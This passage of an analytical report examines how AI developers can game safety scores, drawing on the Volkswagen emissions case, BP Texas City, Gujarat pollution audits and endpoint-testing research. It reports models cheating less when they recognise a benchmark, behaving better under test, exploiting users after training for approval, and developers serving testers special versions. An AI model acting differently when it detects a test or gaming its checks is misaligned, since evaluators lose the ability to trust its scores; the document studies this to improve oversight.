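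A small road study exposed the difference. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them along set routes in varied conditions. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The award for the project was only about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

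Establishing the cause took much longer. Volkswagen employees spent more than 18 months giving regulators innocent technical explanations, while the regulators asked increasingly detailed questions and tested the cars themselves. The company eventually agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of settlements worth $15.7 billion, for a total of about $34,000 per car. Volkswagen also had to start testing its cars on the road with the same type of equipment used to catch it.

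### How far the car cases apply to AI

The table compares the conditions in the two car cases with those AI developers face.

| Condition | Crash ratings | Volkswagen | AI safety scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker knows the test in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes for public tests, partly for private ones |
| The product can recognise the test | No | Yes, because engineers wrote software for it | Often, even if nobody intended it |
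| The law requires a pass before sale | No | Yes | Not in the United States |
| Outsiders can test what customers get | Yes | Yes | Yes for open weights, with less certainty for closed models |
| Outsiders can check scores against real harm | Yes, using deaths in crashes | Yes, by measuring emissions on the road | Rarely |

The closest match is the SUVs whose makers improved only the side that the rating covered. Limited time and a one-sided rating were enough to produce that result without any secret plan. AI developers are in the same position when they concentrate on the behaviour that public tests measure. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of gap between what was tested and what wasn't when they tuned models on a single safety test.

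AI ratings are less certain to bring real gains like those from crash ratings. A car cannot detect a crash test, and a stronger frame protects the driver in any similar crash. FAR.AI's attack tests are the closest AI equivalent, because real attackers use the same techniques. Honesty tests are less like crash tests, because a model may answer honestly only when it detects the test.

IIHS could also check its ratings against deaths, which are hard to hide, unlike workplace injuries that a company can leave unreported. Outsiders have no comparable record for AI models, so a safety score could stop reflecting safety, possibly without anyone being able to show that it had.

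Volkswagen's main motive could arise in AI too, because customers may dislike what a strict safety standard does to the product. But outright cheating is less tempting for an AI developer, which can still sell a model with a poor safety score, whereas Volkswagen could not sell its cars in the United States without passing the test. Cheating would also be harder to prove, because a developer can change a closed model at any time and usually replaces it within months, before an investigation as long as the one into Volkswagen would end.

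For now, a secret scheme like Volkswagen's seems unlikely at a major AI developer, mainly because a public safety score is not yet worth the risk. Developers are much more likely to put most of their effort into what the tests cover, and in some cases to choose the model version, test or grading method that suits them. Both are easy to defend as ordinary engineering. If governments or large customers start to require a minimum public safety score, outright cheating will become more tempting, and current fines would do little to prevent it.

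## What gamed safety scores do to judgments of a developer's culture

A survey of an AI developer's staff might show whether they feel able to raise safety concerns and whether managers act on them. But staff tend to rate their own workplace generously, so a researcher needs an independent result to check the answers against. The safety scores of the developer's models are an obvious candidate. If developers have gamed those scores, the check can lead the researcher to dismiss a good survey or trust a worthless indicator of culture.

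### Checking an indicator against an outcome

Researchers validate an indicator by calculating how closely it correlates with an outcome that people care about. Most surveys in this field measure safety climate, meaning workers' shared perceptions of how their company treats safety, and the natural outcome to compare it with is an accident rate. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* criticizes most studies for never making this comparison. Those studies showed only that answers differed between groups of workers, such as age groups.

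The comparison also needs a good outcome measure. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006) points out that studies linking climate to injuries rarely allow for how dangerous each industry is. A roofing firm with excellent habits may still have more injuries than a careless accounting firm. Even without any dishonesty, injury rates partly reflect the work itself, a problem called criterion contamination.

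Capability also affects AI safety scores. The general factor that Petrova and Burden found across their 37 kinds of behaviour correlates at 0.72 with an index of model capability, so capability accounts for about half of its variation. Researchers can adjust for capability or for the hazards of an industry because both are on record, but they can't adjust for gaming in the same way because nobody has a record of how much each developer has gamed its scores.

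### How gaming changes the correlation

Let c be the strength of a developer's culture, q the true safety of its models and g its gaming ability, each with a variance of 1. As in the earlier model of stakes, the published score is q + s·g, where s is the stake. Suppose culture and true safety correlate at 0.5, which is roughly the result if the first two links in the chain from culture to score each have a correlation of 0.7. The real correlation is probably lower.

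A correlation is the covariance of two quantities, a measure of how far they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. With variances of 1, this gives

correlation of culture with score = (r_cq + s·r_cg) / √(1 + s² + 2s·r_qg)

where r_cq is the correlation between culture and true safety, r_cg between culture and gaming ability, and r_qg between true safety and gaming ability.

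If gaming ability has nothing to do with culture or true safety, the last two are zero. At a stake of 1 the result is

0.5 / √2 = 0.35

Gaming has only added noise here, but culture now accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores instead of 25%.

Weak cultures may well game more, however. Let the correlation between culture and gaming ability be −0.5. Gaming ability will then also go with less safe models, because weak cultures tend to produce both. If culture is the only reason for that connection, r_qg is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. At a stake of 1, the correlation of culture with the score is

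(0.5 − 0.5) / √(1 + 1 − 0.5) = 0

and at a stake of 1.5 it is

(0.5 − 0.75) / √(1 + 2.25 − 0.75) = −0.16

| Stake (s) | Correlation of culture with score if gaming is unrelated to culture | Correlation if weak cultures game more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.22 | −0.25 |

In the last column, at a stake of 1, the extra gaming by developers with weaker cultures exactly offsets the lower safety of their models. At higher stakes, the extra gaming outweighs the difference in safety, so anyone who trusted the scores would on average prefer the developers with weaker cultures.

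The example assumes linear relationships and the same stake for every developer. The published scores would be the same no matter how many of the added points reflect real improvement.

The result of exactly zero depends on the assumed correlation of −0.5 between culture and gaming ability, which nobody has measured. If it were −0.2, the correlation between culture and the score would be 0.22 at a stake of 1 and would reach zero only at a stake of 2.5. If strong cultures were better at gaming, with a correlation of +0.5, culture's correlation with the score at a stake of 1 would be 0.63, higher than its correlation with true safety. But a negative correlation seems more likely, because gaming ability in this model includes willingness to cheat.

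### How a worthless indicator passes

A researcher can't observe culture directly and has to rely on a survey. If the survey correlates at 0.7 with culture and its errors are random, every figure in the table is multiplied by 0.7. Without gaming, the survey would correlate at 0.35 with model safety. At a stake of 1, it would correlate at 0.25 with the score if gaming were unrelated to culture. If developers with weak cultures gamed more, that correlation would be zero, and the researcher might discard a good survey.

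Now take an indicator that has nothing to do with true safety, such as how polished a developer's safety documents look. Managers who care a lot about appearances might want both polished documents and high scores, so let polish correlate at 0.5 with gaming ability. At a stake of 1, its correlation with the score is

(0 + 0.5) / √2 = 0.35

which is exactly what culture itself achieves when gaming is unrelated to culture. At a stake of 2, polish reaches 0.45 and culture only 0.22. A researcher who chose indicators by how well they predicted safety scores would keep the polish and drop the culture.

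This second error may be worse because it looks like success, whereas a survey that fails validation at least prompts someone to ask why. An indicator that passes could be included in company report cards, which would give developers a reason to polish their documents further.

### Too few developers to tell

The number of major AI developers is small enough that chance alone can produce large correlations. The usual test converts a correlation r among n developers into

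t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With eight developers, t has to exceed 2.45 to reach the customary 5% significance level. Solving for r gives

2.45 / √(2.45² + 6) = 0.71

In a study of eight developers, a correlation has to be at least 0.71 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, the study has only about a one in four chance of getting a result that high. If gaming has lowered the correlation to 0.35, the chance is about one in seven. In either case, a significant result will overestimate the correlation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, a study would need about 29 developers if it is 0.5 and about 60 if it is 0.35.

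Testing more models doesn't solve this problem. The 24 models in Petrova and Burden's study come from only nine developers, three of which have one model each. If the models were 24 independent cases, a correlation of about 0.40 would be significant, but with nine developers it has to reach 0.67. The higher threshold is the right one for questions about culture, because models from the same company are products of the same culture and probably the same gaming habits.

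We can conclude very little from a near-zero correlation among eight developers. The survey may be bad, the developers may have gamed their scores, or the sample may be unrepresentative by chance.

### Injuries that companies did not record

In a real case from workplace safety, companies with weaker safety cultures distorted their injury records more. American employers must keep a log of work injuries for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator. Probst and colleagues (2008) compared contractors' logs with medical claims at a large construction site, where one insurance programme covered all the companies. They also surveyed 1,390 workers at 38 companies about safety climate.

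The companies logged 3.11 injuries per 100 workers a year, and another 10.90 per 100 should have been logged but were not. According to the summary in *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, companies with a poor safety climate left out 81% of eligible injuries, and those with a positive climate left out 47%.

These percentages are enough to reverse a comparison. Imagine that a company with a poor climate has 10 injuries per 100 workers and one with a positive climate has 5. The first records 19% of its injuries and the second 53%, so their published rates are

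10 × 0.19 = 1.9 and 5 × 0.53 = 2.65

The company with half as many injuries has a published rate about 40% higher. To look better, it would need at least 64% fewer injuries than the other company.

Most unreported injuries are probably not part of a scheme to hide them. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 135 plumbers, pipefitters and other union members. Of the 36 who had at some time failed to report an injury, 72% said it was too small to need reporting. But a quarter feared that contractors wouldn't hire them again, and 14% wanted the bonus for losing no work time. The sample is small and only 22% of the workers contacted replied, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

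In an earlier study of manufacturing workers that Moore and colleagues describe, the pressure came more clearly from managers, who had set unrealistic targets for recordable injuries. About 30% of the workers had lost time or worked under restrictions because of an injury, but only 5% had an injury in the official log. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review, confirms that underreporting is common, although estimates of its size vary with the method.

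Whatever the reasons, the published figure distorts judgments of culture in the same way, by making the companies where workers are least willing to speak up look safer than they are. A researcher who compared a climate survey with the official logs would find a weaker link than the real one, or possibly one in the opposite direction.

AI developers could produce the same reversal through selective reporting. In the earlier example, publishing the best of ten runs made a true failure rate of 4% look like about 2.65%. A more careful developer with a true rate of 3% would look worse if it published its average. Close monitoring can also make a developer look worse, because one that watches its agents closely and discloses what it finds will have a longer list of incidents than one that rarely looks.

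### The low injury rate at Texas City

Even an accurate figure can mislead if it covers the wrong danger. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City oil refinery restarted a unit after maintenance and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 contractors working in and around trailers near the stack and injuring 180 other people. According to EHS Today, contract workers had just come back from a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record.

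The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) concluded that the refinery's injury record had been part of the problem. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) calls the very low rate of personal injuries a misleading indicator of process safety, which is the control of the risk of fires, explosions and leaks. A refinery can prevent most slips, falls and vehicle accidents while its pipes corrode.

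In 2003 and 2004, the injury rate was the only safety measure in the BP refinery's bonus plan. Safety counted for 10% of the total and "cost leadership" for 50%. The refinery also had a process safety group, which tracked equipment inspections and tests of relief valves, but none of those figures affected anyone's bonus. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of measured and unmeasured work, except that BP could measure the neglected task and chose not to reward it.

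The injury rate misled people outside the refinery too. CSB found that OSHA's focus on inspecting workplaces with high injury rates had distracted it from rarer catastrophes. Investors or regulators who used safety scores to decide which AI developers to examine closely could make the same mistake.

At the CSB's urging, BP also commissioned an independent review of its five US refineries, led by former secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable, which created a "false sense of confidence". The panel judged culture more directly, by surveying the workforce, interviewing staff and managers, visiting the refineries and having technical consultants review them. It found a very open and trusting environment at one refinery, Cherry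 Point, but not at Texas City or two others.

So the cultures did differ, and people with enough access could see the differences. But the panel got that access only after 15 people had died, and with BP's cooperation.

People in the refining industry kept citing injury rates after the Texas City explosion. Safety+Health quotes an industry representative responding to a union's criticism. He or she compared refineries' 2008 rate of 1.1 injuries per 100 workers with a rate of 5 for manufacturing as a whole. Bill Hoyle, a retired CSB investigations manager who advised the union, replied that Texas City had also had a very low rate while its safety culture was "in shambles".

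Investigators studied Texas City because the refinery exploded. Refineries with low injury rates and no disasters don't get this kind of investigation, so this one case can't show how often a low rate hides a bad culture. It does show that a large company can treat a low rate as evidence of a good culture for years, despite warnings such as leaks and deaths. Texas City had recorded 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion.

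### Why a bad score is better evidence than a good one

People usually want to judge a single developer, but correlations describe a group. Suppose half of all developers have a strong culture and half have a weak one. Without gaming, 90% of the strong ones and 40% of the weak ones would get a good score on a safety test. A good score then raises the chance that a developer has a strong culture from 50% to 69%, and a bad score lowers it to 14%.

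If half of the weak developers that would have scored badly get good scores by gaming the metric, the share of weak developers with good scores rises from 40% to 70%. A good score then raises the chance of a strong culture to only 56%. A bad score still lowers it to 25%, so it is less informative than before but still much more informative than a good score.

This assumes that outsiders run the test and publish every result. If developers choose what to publish, a bad score may come from an unusually candid developer, and readers should hold it against that developer less.

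### What each kind of score still reveals

Gaming affects some safety scores more than others. A score is more useful for judging culture if it is hard to raise without real improvement. It is also more useful if real improvement requires the developer to give up something it wants, such as speed or sales, because that is when culture matters. The entries in the table are judgments on both criteria, based on the evidence so far.

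| Trait | How easily a developer could game it | What a high score suggests about culture | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Very easily, by declining more | Almost nothing | Neglect, or a deliberate choice to be permissive |
| Resistance to attack | With difficulty, if the attackers adapt | Sustained investment in safeguards | Neglect of known defences |
| Honesty | Easily on fixed tests | Something, if results from ordinary use agree | Willingness to please users at their expense |
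| Agents staying within their authority | Easily on recognisable traps, with difficulty in ordinary work | A good deal, if the evidence comes from ordinary work | Speed put ahead of care |
| Avoiding over-refusal | Very easily, by answering everything | Nothing by itself | Clumsy training or excessive caution |

Refusal rates on plainly harmful requests do little to tell developers apart, because most already do well. The average model scored 4.65 out of 5 for handling harmful content in Petrova and Burden's tests. Refusing to help with a chemical weapon also loses a developer almost no customers, so even a careless company would train its models to refuse, if only to avoid a scandal.

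Robustness, or resistance to attack, was the weakest category for 14 of the same 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which came first overall, scored 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness. A developer can prepare for known attacks, but keeping up with attackers who change their methods takes continuing work. High scores may partly reflect wealth, since a rich company can afford better filters. A low score is harder to excuse when the developer could have copied the defences, as in FAR.AI's tests.

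A model's honesty would be excellent evidence about its developer's culture if anyone could measure it reliably. Making a model honest can put its developer at a disadvantage, because users like agreement and a model that admits it hasn't finished a job looks less capable than one that pretends it has. But a developer can raise an honesty score with an extra instruction or a more lenient grading rule.

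An honesty score also describes a model as it is today. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) further trained 11 small open models to please simulated users. Half of these users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. They then checked whether safety scores from before this training had predicted how far the models would learn to exploit such users.

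Most of the safety scores did not predict harmful behaviour well. Jailbreak scores, for example, had correlations between −0.09 and 0.21 with harmful behaviour in the three settings. Scores for avoiding sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, had a much stronger correlation of −0.87 in the setting where users asked for advice. But larger models also behaved worse in that setting (a correlation of 0.81), and 11 models are too few to tell whether sycophancy or size explains the behaviour. In a setting where the model acted as a therapist, sycophancy scores were not useful predictors, and larger models behaved better.

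These were small models in artificial settings, but the result still matters for judging culture, because a developer has to weigh safety against sales when it decides whether to train a model harder for users' approval. A good score on the current model may be weak evidence of how its successor will behave after that decision.

**Staying within authority.** An agent that stops to ask permission finishes fewer tasks, so developers sacrifice some task performance for this trait. The score's value as evidence depends on how it was measured. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated much less when told that it was in a benchmark, so a score from traps that models can recognise could be far too high. Arena's sessions with people doing their own work are harder to recognise as tests. Tests of whether a model accepts human oversight in conversation are less useful, because models barely differ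 on them. This was the easiest of Petrova and Burden's six categories, with an average of 4.24 and only 0.80 points between the best model and the worst.

Answering harmless requests pleases customers, so every developer has a commercial reason to keep over-refusal low. The over-refusal score is useful mainly alongside the refusal rate for harmful requests. A model that does well on both shows that its developer is skilled at training, but not that the developer prioritizes safety.

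Combining the traits into one overall score would help less than it seems. The score would probably be stable, since the general factor in Petrova and Burden's data accounts for 60% of the variation between models. But the researchers warn that this factor may exist because developers apply similar training to all these traits at once. The test scenarios are also public, and a developer could train on every category as easily as on one.

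### Whether effort on a score shows commitment

Some people would say that worry about gaming overlooks the effort behind a safety score, which is evidence of a developer's priorities even if the score exaggerates the result. Raising the score takes engineers and computing time that the developer could have used to make its model more capable, and they would argue that a developer that didn't care about safety wouldn't bother.

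A developer that doesn't defend against well-known attacks, or doesn't publish any safety results, is probably less concerned about safety than one that does. Suppose four of ten developers care about safety, four care mainly about looking safe, and two care about neither. Visible effort rules out the last two, which raises the chance that a given developer cares about safety from 40% to 50%.

It can't separate the first two groups, though, unless the effort is harder for a company that cares only about appearances. With gaming, the effort is probably easier for that company, because it has no scruples about how it raises a score and so can do it with less work than a company that insists on real improvement.

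BP worked hard to reduce personal injuries at Texas City. In 2004 it expanded a programme in which workers watched one another for unsafe behaviour, trained nearly all the refinery's employees in it and collected 48,000 observations. The effort was genuine, and the Baker panel acknowledged that personal safety had improved significantly. But in 1999 and again in 2005, BP set a target of cutting budgets by 25%, while much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. Someone who judged BP's priorities by its safety campaign would have been right that it took preventing falls seriously, but wrong to assume the same about explosions.

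A better version of the argument is that trying to raise a score changes the company, because engineers hired to do it may find real problems and press managers to fix them. That seems plausible, but it depends on whether managers listen. BP's Texas City refinery already had a manager and four coordinators working on process safety, and the Baker panel found that people in such roles at BP had too little power to influence strategic decisions.

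Effort is much better evidence of a developer's culture when the company gives something up for it and gets no public credit. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example. Outsiders rarely hear about such decisions, and they cannot count how often a developer got a similar result and released the model anyway.

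## Detecting gaming and designing scores that resist it

No remedy stops every kind of gaming. Testing with new questions reveals when a developer has trained its model on the old ones, but not when it gives testers a better-behaved version than customers get. Most remedies also require money or secrecy, and many raters need the goodwill of the companies they rate.

### Keeping questions private

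Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private. MLCommons, an industry consortium, divides the prompts of its AILuminate safety benchmark into a practice set for developers and a hidden set for official grades.

Private questions become less useful once they are used, because the developer of a closed model receives each one when a tester sends it. The safest approach is to use each question in only one round of testing. This is expensive, because developers release new models every few months and the tester has to keep paying people to write questions. Suppose a tester has 1,200 questions. Using them all at once would measure a 10% failure rate with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, but leave none for the next round. Using 300 at a time would make them last four rounds, but double the standard error to about 1.7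 points.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could read the tasks in two programming benchmarks, which is how it discovered that many were faulty. A private safety test might have as many bad questions, and a developer with an unfairly low score couldn't prove that the score was unfair. Publishing retired questions would let outsiders check them, but only after the scores had come out.

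Keeping questions private doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones either, as the experiment with Olmo 3 showed. If AILuminate's hidden prompts closely resemble its practice prompts, they will expose a model that memorised the practice set, but probably not one trained on thousands of prompts its developer generated in the same style.

### The gap between public and held-out scores

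A model that does much better on a public test than on a held-out one may owe part of its public score to gaming. But the held-out test may just be harder. Comparing several developers helps to separate the two explanations:

excess gap = a developer's gap − the average gap of the other developers

Suppose four developers' models each face 500 harmful requests from a public test and 500 from a held-out test.

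| Developer | Refusal rate, public test | Refusal rate, held-out test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 84% | 12 points |
| B | 90% | 79% | 11 points |
| C | 97% | 70% | 27 points |
| D | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

The other three lose 11 points on average, so C's excess gap is 16 points. C also falls from first place to last. With this many questions, chance could shift the excess gap by about 5 points either way, so the gap is clearly real. With only 50 held-out questions, that shift could be about 14 points, and C's result would be barely distinguishable from bad luck.

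The comparison doesn't show why the other developers lost 11 points. The held-out test may be harder, or all of them may have gamed the public test to a similar degree. To check, evaluators could give both tests to an older open-weight model released before the public test existed. If it scores about the same on both, a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the 11-point drop.

A small gap doesn't rule out gaming by a developer, because some kinds of gaming raise both scores. A model that refuses almost everything will do well on both tests. So will a special version that only testers can reach, or a model that recognises both as tests and behaves better in them.

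### When a gap says something about culture

A customer can discount an inflated score without knowing why it is inflated, but someone judging the developer's culture needs to know whether people there inflated it knowingly. One gap between scores is fairly weak evidence that they did.

Suppose one developer in ten games its scores. Gaming produces a large excess gap on a given test 60% of the time, while accidents such as leaked questions produce one for 10% of the developers that don't game. A large gap on one test raises the chance that the developer is gaming from 10% to 40%, and a large gap on a second test raises it to 80%. But the 80% figure assumes that accidents on the two tests are unrelated, and a developer that carelessly copied text from the internet could have picked up questions from both.

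The gap between a model's public and held-out test scores is very weak evidence about its developer's culture if the held-out test covers something different, such as requests in another language or attacks spread over a long conversation. A low score on that test may show a real weakness, but a developer can have a weakness without having gamed anything. The comparison works best when the two tests cover the same dangers but have different authors and formats.

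Readers can usually judge a developer better by what it knew and what it did next than by the size of the gap between its public and held-out scores. A company that got poor results on its own held-out tests and advertised only the public score has misled people. One that reports memorisation in its own model, as OpenAI did when it retired SWE-bench Verified, has given readers a reason to trust it a little more, even though its score was inflated.

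### Real tasks and ordinary accounts

Testers can also take their tests from real use, as Arena does for its Alignment Index. Developers then have no fixed list to train on, and models have fewer clues that someone is testing them. If a developer trains its model on the tasks people bring, the improvement is likely to be real, because those are the tasks people will use the model for.

The drawback is that serious failures are rare. A tester needs about 100,000 sessions per model to observe ten cases of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. Testing 27 models would take 2.7 million sessions, 30 times as many as Arena used. The tester also has to protect users' privacy and pay for a person or a model to judge what happened. So someone still has to write tests for rare dangers, such as a model helping with chemical weapons.

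As another precaution, testers can buy access through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer can't recognize them and give them a stricter version of the model or a stronger filter. A road study exposed Volkswagen in a similar way, by measuring emissions from cars that ran cleanly only in the official test.

Testing safety anonymously through ordinary accounts is difficult because the test requests look like real misuse. A developer will probably, and rightly, close an account that sends thousands of requests for help with weapons. If each account could send 50 such requests before attracting attention, a test with 5,000 requests would need 100 accounts, and opening them might break the developer's terms of use. The developer could still recognise requests from a public test, and a model that detects tests from their content would still do so.

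### Checking which model an endpoint serves

Arena relies on developers to confirm in writing that the version it tested is the one they will release. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a statistical check that outsiders can run without access to model internals, because it compares only the text that two endpoints produce.

The tester picks about 25 prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles, and has each endpoint continue every prompt ten times, which gives about 250 texts per endpoint. A model's wording varies from one attempt to the next, so even two copies of the same model will produce different texts. The tester therefore checks whether texts from different endpoints differ more than texts from the same endpoint do.

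To find out, the tester compares texts in pairs, always for the same prompt, and records the share of positions where both have the same word or piece of a word. The distance between endpoints P and Q is then

distance = S(P,P) + S(Q,Q) − 2 × S(P,Q)

where S(P,P) is the average match between two texts from P, S(Q,Q) is the same for Q, and S(P,Q) is the average match between one text from each. If both endpoints serve the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. If they are 20%, 22% and 18%, the distance is 0.20 + 0.22 − 0.36 = 0.06.

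The last step is to estimate how large a distance chance alone could produce. One way is to mix the texts from both endpoints, split them randomly into two groups, and calculate the distance again. The tester repeats this 1,000 times and concludes that the endpoints differ if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. If the endpoints are identical, the test will wrongly find a difference about 5% of the time.

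With ten texts per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had altered in ways a company might, such as storing the weights less precisely to save money or adding a hidden watermark to the output. It was much worse at detecting the mildest loss of precision. It detected extra training more than half the time after only 42 steps, even when the training was on computer code and the prompts were from Wikipedia. It always distinguished models from different families, but it distinguished two Llama models only about three times in four.

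Gao and colleagues then checked 31 endpoints at nine companies that were hosting Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They lowered the false alarm rate to 1%, repeated each test ten times, and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the repeats found a difference. Eleven failed. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each check cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclosed this and didn't share the results with any of the companies before publication.

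The companies were probably saving money rather than gaming a score, but the same test could expose gaming. A rater could compare the model a developer gives it with the one an ordinary customer account reaches. Running both checks on the same day would keep a routine update from looking like cheating. This comparison would very likely have caught Meta's experimental Maverick.

For safety scores, the prompts have to include harmful requests, because a filter that blocks only questions about weapons wouldn't change how a model continues a Wikipedia article. A difference between endpoints doesn't show that either is less safe, since a watermark alone can cause a difference. The comparison can't detect a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, because both endpoints serve the same model.

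Researchers have since developed other versions of this check. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one reply per prompt from the suspect endpoint. The tester also needs typically 100 replies per prompt from their own copy of the model, along with that copy's probabilities for each token, so the check works only for models whose weights the tester has. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often agents choose each tool in a set of standard situations, which is more useful for testing agents than comparing their wording.

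### Publishing every variant, or limiting them

To stop developers from testing many variants and publishing only the best, Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. They also want a public limit on private testing, such as three variants per developer at a time. These are the first two of their five recommendations, which the table compares with the October 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

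| Recommendation from Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Applies to public models only. Developers see scores for unreleased models privately and can withdraw those models |
| Set a public limit on private variants | No number, only "our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | No equal shares. Arena can retire a model if, for example, a newer version exists |
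| Choose which models meet by how uncertain their ratings are | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena has fully adopted only the last recommendation. This was an improvement, because Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had stopped appearing without notice, while the official list of retired models included 47. A model's rating can become unreliable when it is no longer compared with new opponents.

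The fourth is partly in place. Singh and colleagues found that models from OpenAI or Google had appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, about ten times the highest share for a developer like the Allen Institute for AI. Arena says it reweights the votes, so unequal appearances don't bias the ratings. That may be right, but developers whose models appear more often still collect more prompts to train on.

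Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the rules, listed extra appearances for new or leading models as an example of the adjustments. It also let developers choose a system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before each conversation. The October version mentions neither practice, but Arena may still allow both.

To be useful, a limit on the number of variants a developer can test has to cover the whole period before a release. If the limit were only three at a time, a developer could test three, withdraw them, and test three more, reaching 27 variants after nine batches. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical variants would be expected to gain about 13 points by luck, compared with about 5 for the best of three.

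Publishing every score would also let competitors see what a developer was working on, so some developers might stop testing on Arena and choose among variants privately. A developer with a copy of a public safety test can already run it as often as it likes without anyone knowing. Publication rules therefore work best when the questions are private, because the developer then has to go through the rater to run the test.

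A simpler remedy for luck is for the developer to choose its variant using one set of results and for the rater to publish a score based only on a second set. If the second set uses different prompts, it will on average show the model's true failure rate, however lucky the first set was. Arena partly does this by marking a score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release, but it's unclear from its rules whether it then discards the earlier votes. The remedy fails if the developer can ask for another run whenever it dislikes the result.

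Private testing also gives developers data. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* offered them up to 20% of the votes on their unreleased models, and Arena still shares conversations from these tests to help developers improve. This data may well lead to better models, but it also helps developers train models to suit the preferences of Arena's visitors. For safety tests, a rater could return only the overall score and a few examples of failures.

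### Raters who need the companies they rate

All of these remedies depend on a rater willing to publish unwelcome results, and Arena now has a commercial reason to hesitate. According to *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, the laboratories that Arena ranks also pay it for private evaluations, and it has run more than 300 tests of unreleased models. Sacra treats this as a threat to public trust but does not show that a payment ever changed a ranking. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work. Gray Swan, which also sells evaluations, has a similar conflict of interest.

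Refusing payment helps, but doesn't make a rater fully independent. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. A rater that needs early access to the next model has some reason to stay on good terms with its developer. But a rater known for leniency would lose the trust that makes its work valuable.

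### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must submit a yearly pollution audit. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 plants, selected at random, for two years.

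The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than it cost to take all the required readings, so some auditors were probably not taking them. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit on particles in the air. When engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure particles, 59% of their readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. They often put the false figure just below the limit, presumably to avoid attention.

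For the plants in the new scheme, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges rechecked 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors by accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

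Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants can choose them, even with rechecks, and a plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody rechecks the readings. The package didn't end false reporting. Auditors in the new scheme still put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

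A similar scheme for AI might have developers pay into a common fund, with someone else assigning the raters and a second laboratory repeating one test in five. The second laboratory would need to use the same questions and the same version of the model, or an honest report could look false. In Gujarat, the regulator had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. An AI developer with a bad safety score faces no comparable penalty, so more accurate scores might do less to change its behaviour.

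### Assessors inside the companies

Scoreboards test the models that developers submit. In late 2026 some outside assessors began working inside the companies, where they can see how a developer got its results. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model misses a good deal, because some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures and norms, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. These practices are much closer to safety culture than a refusal rate is.

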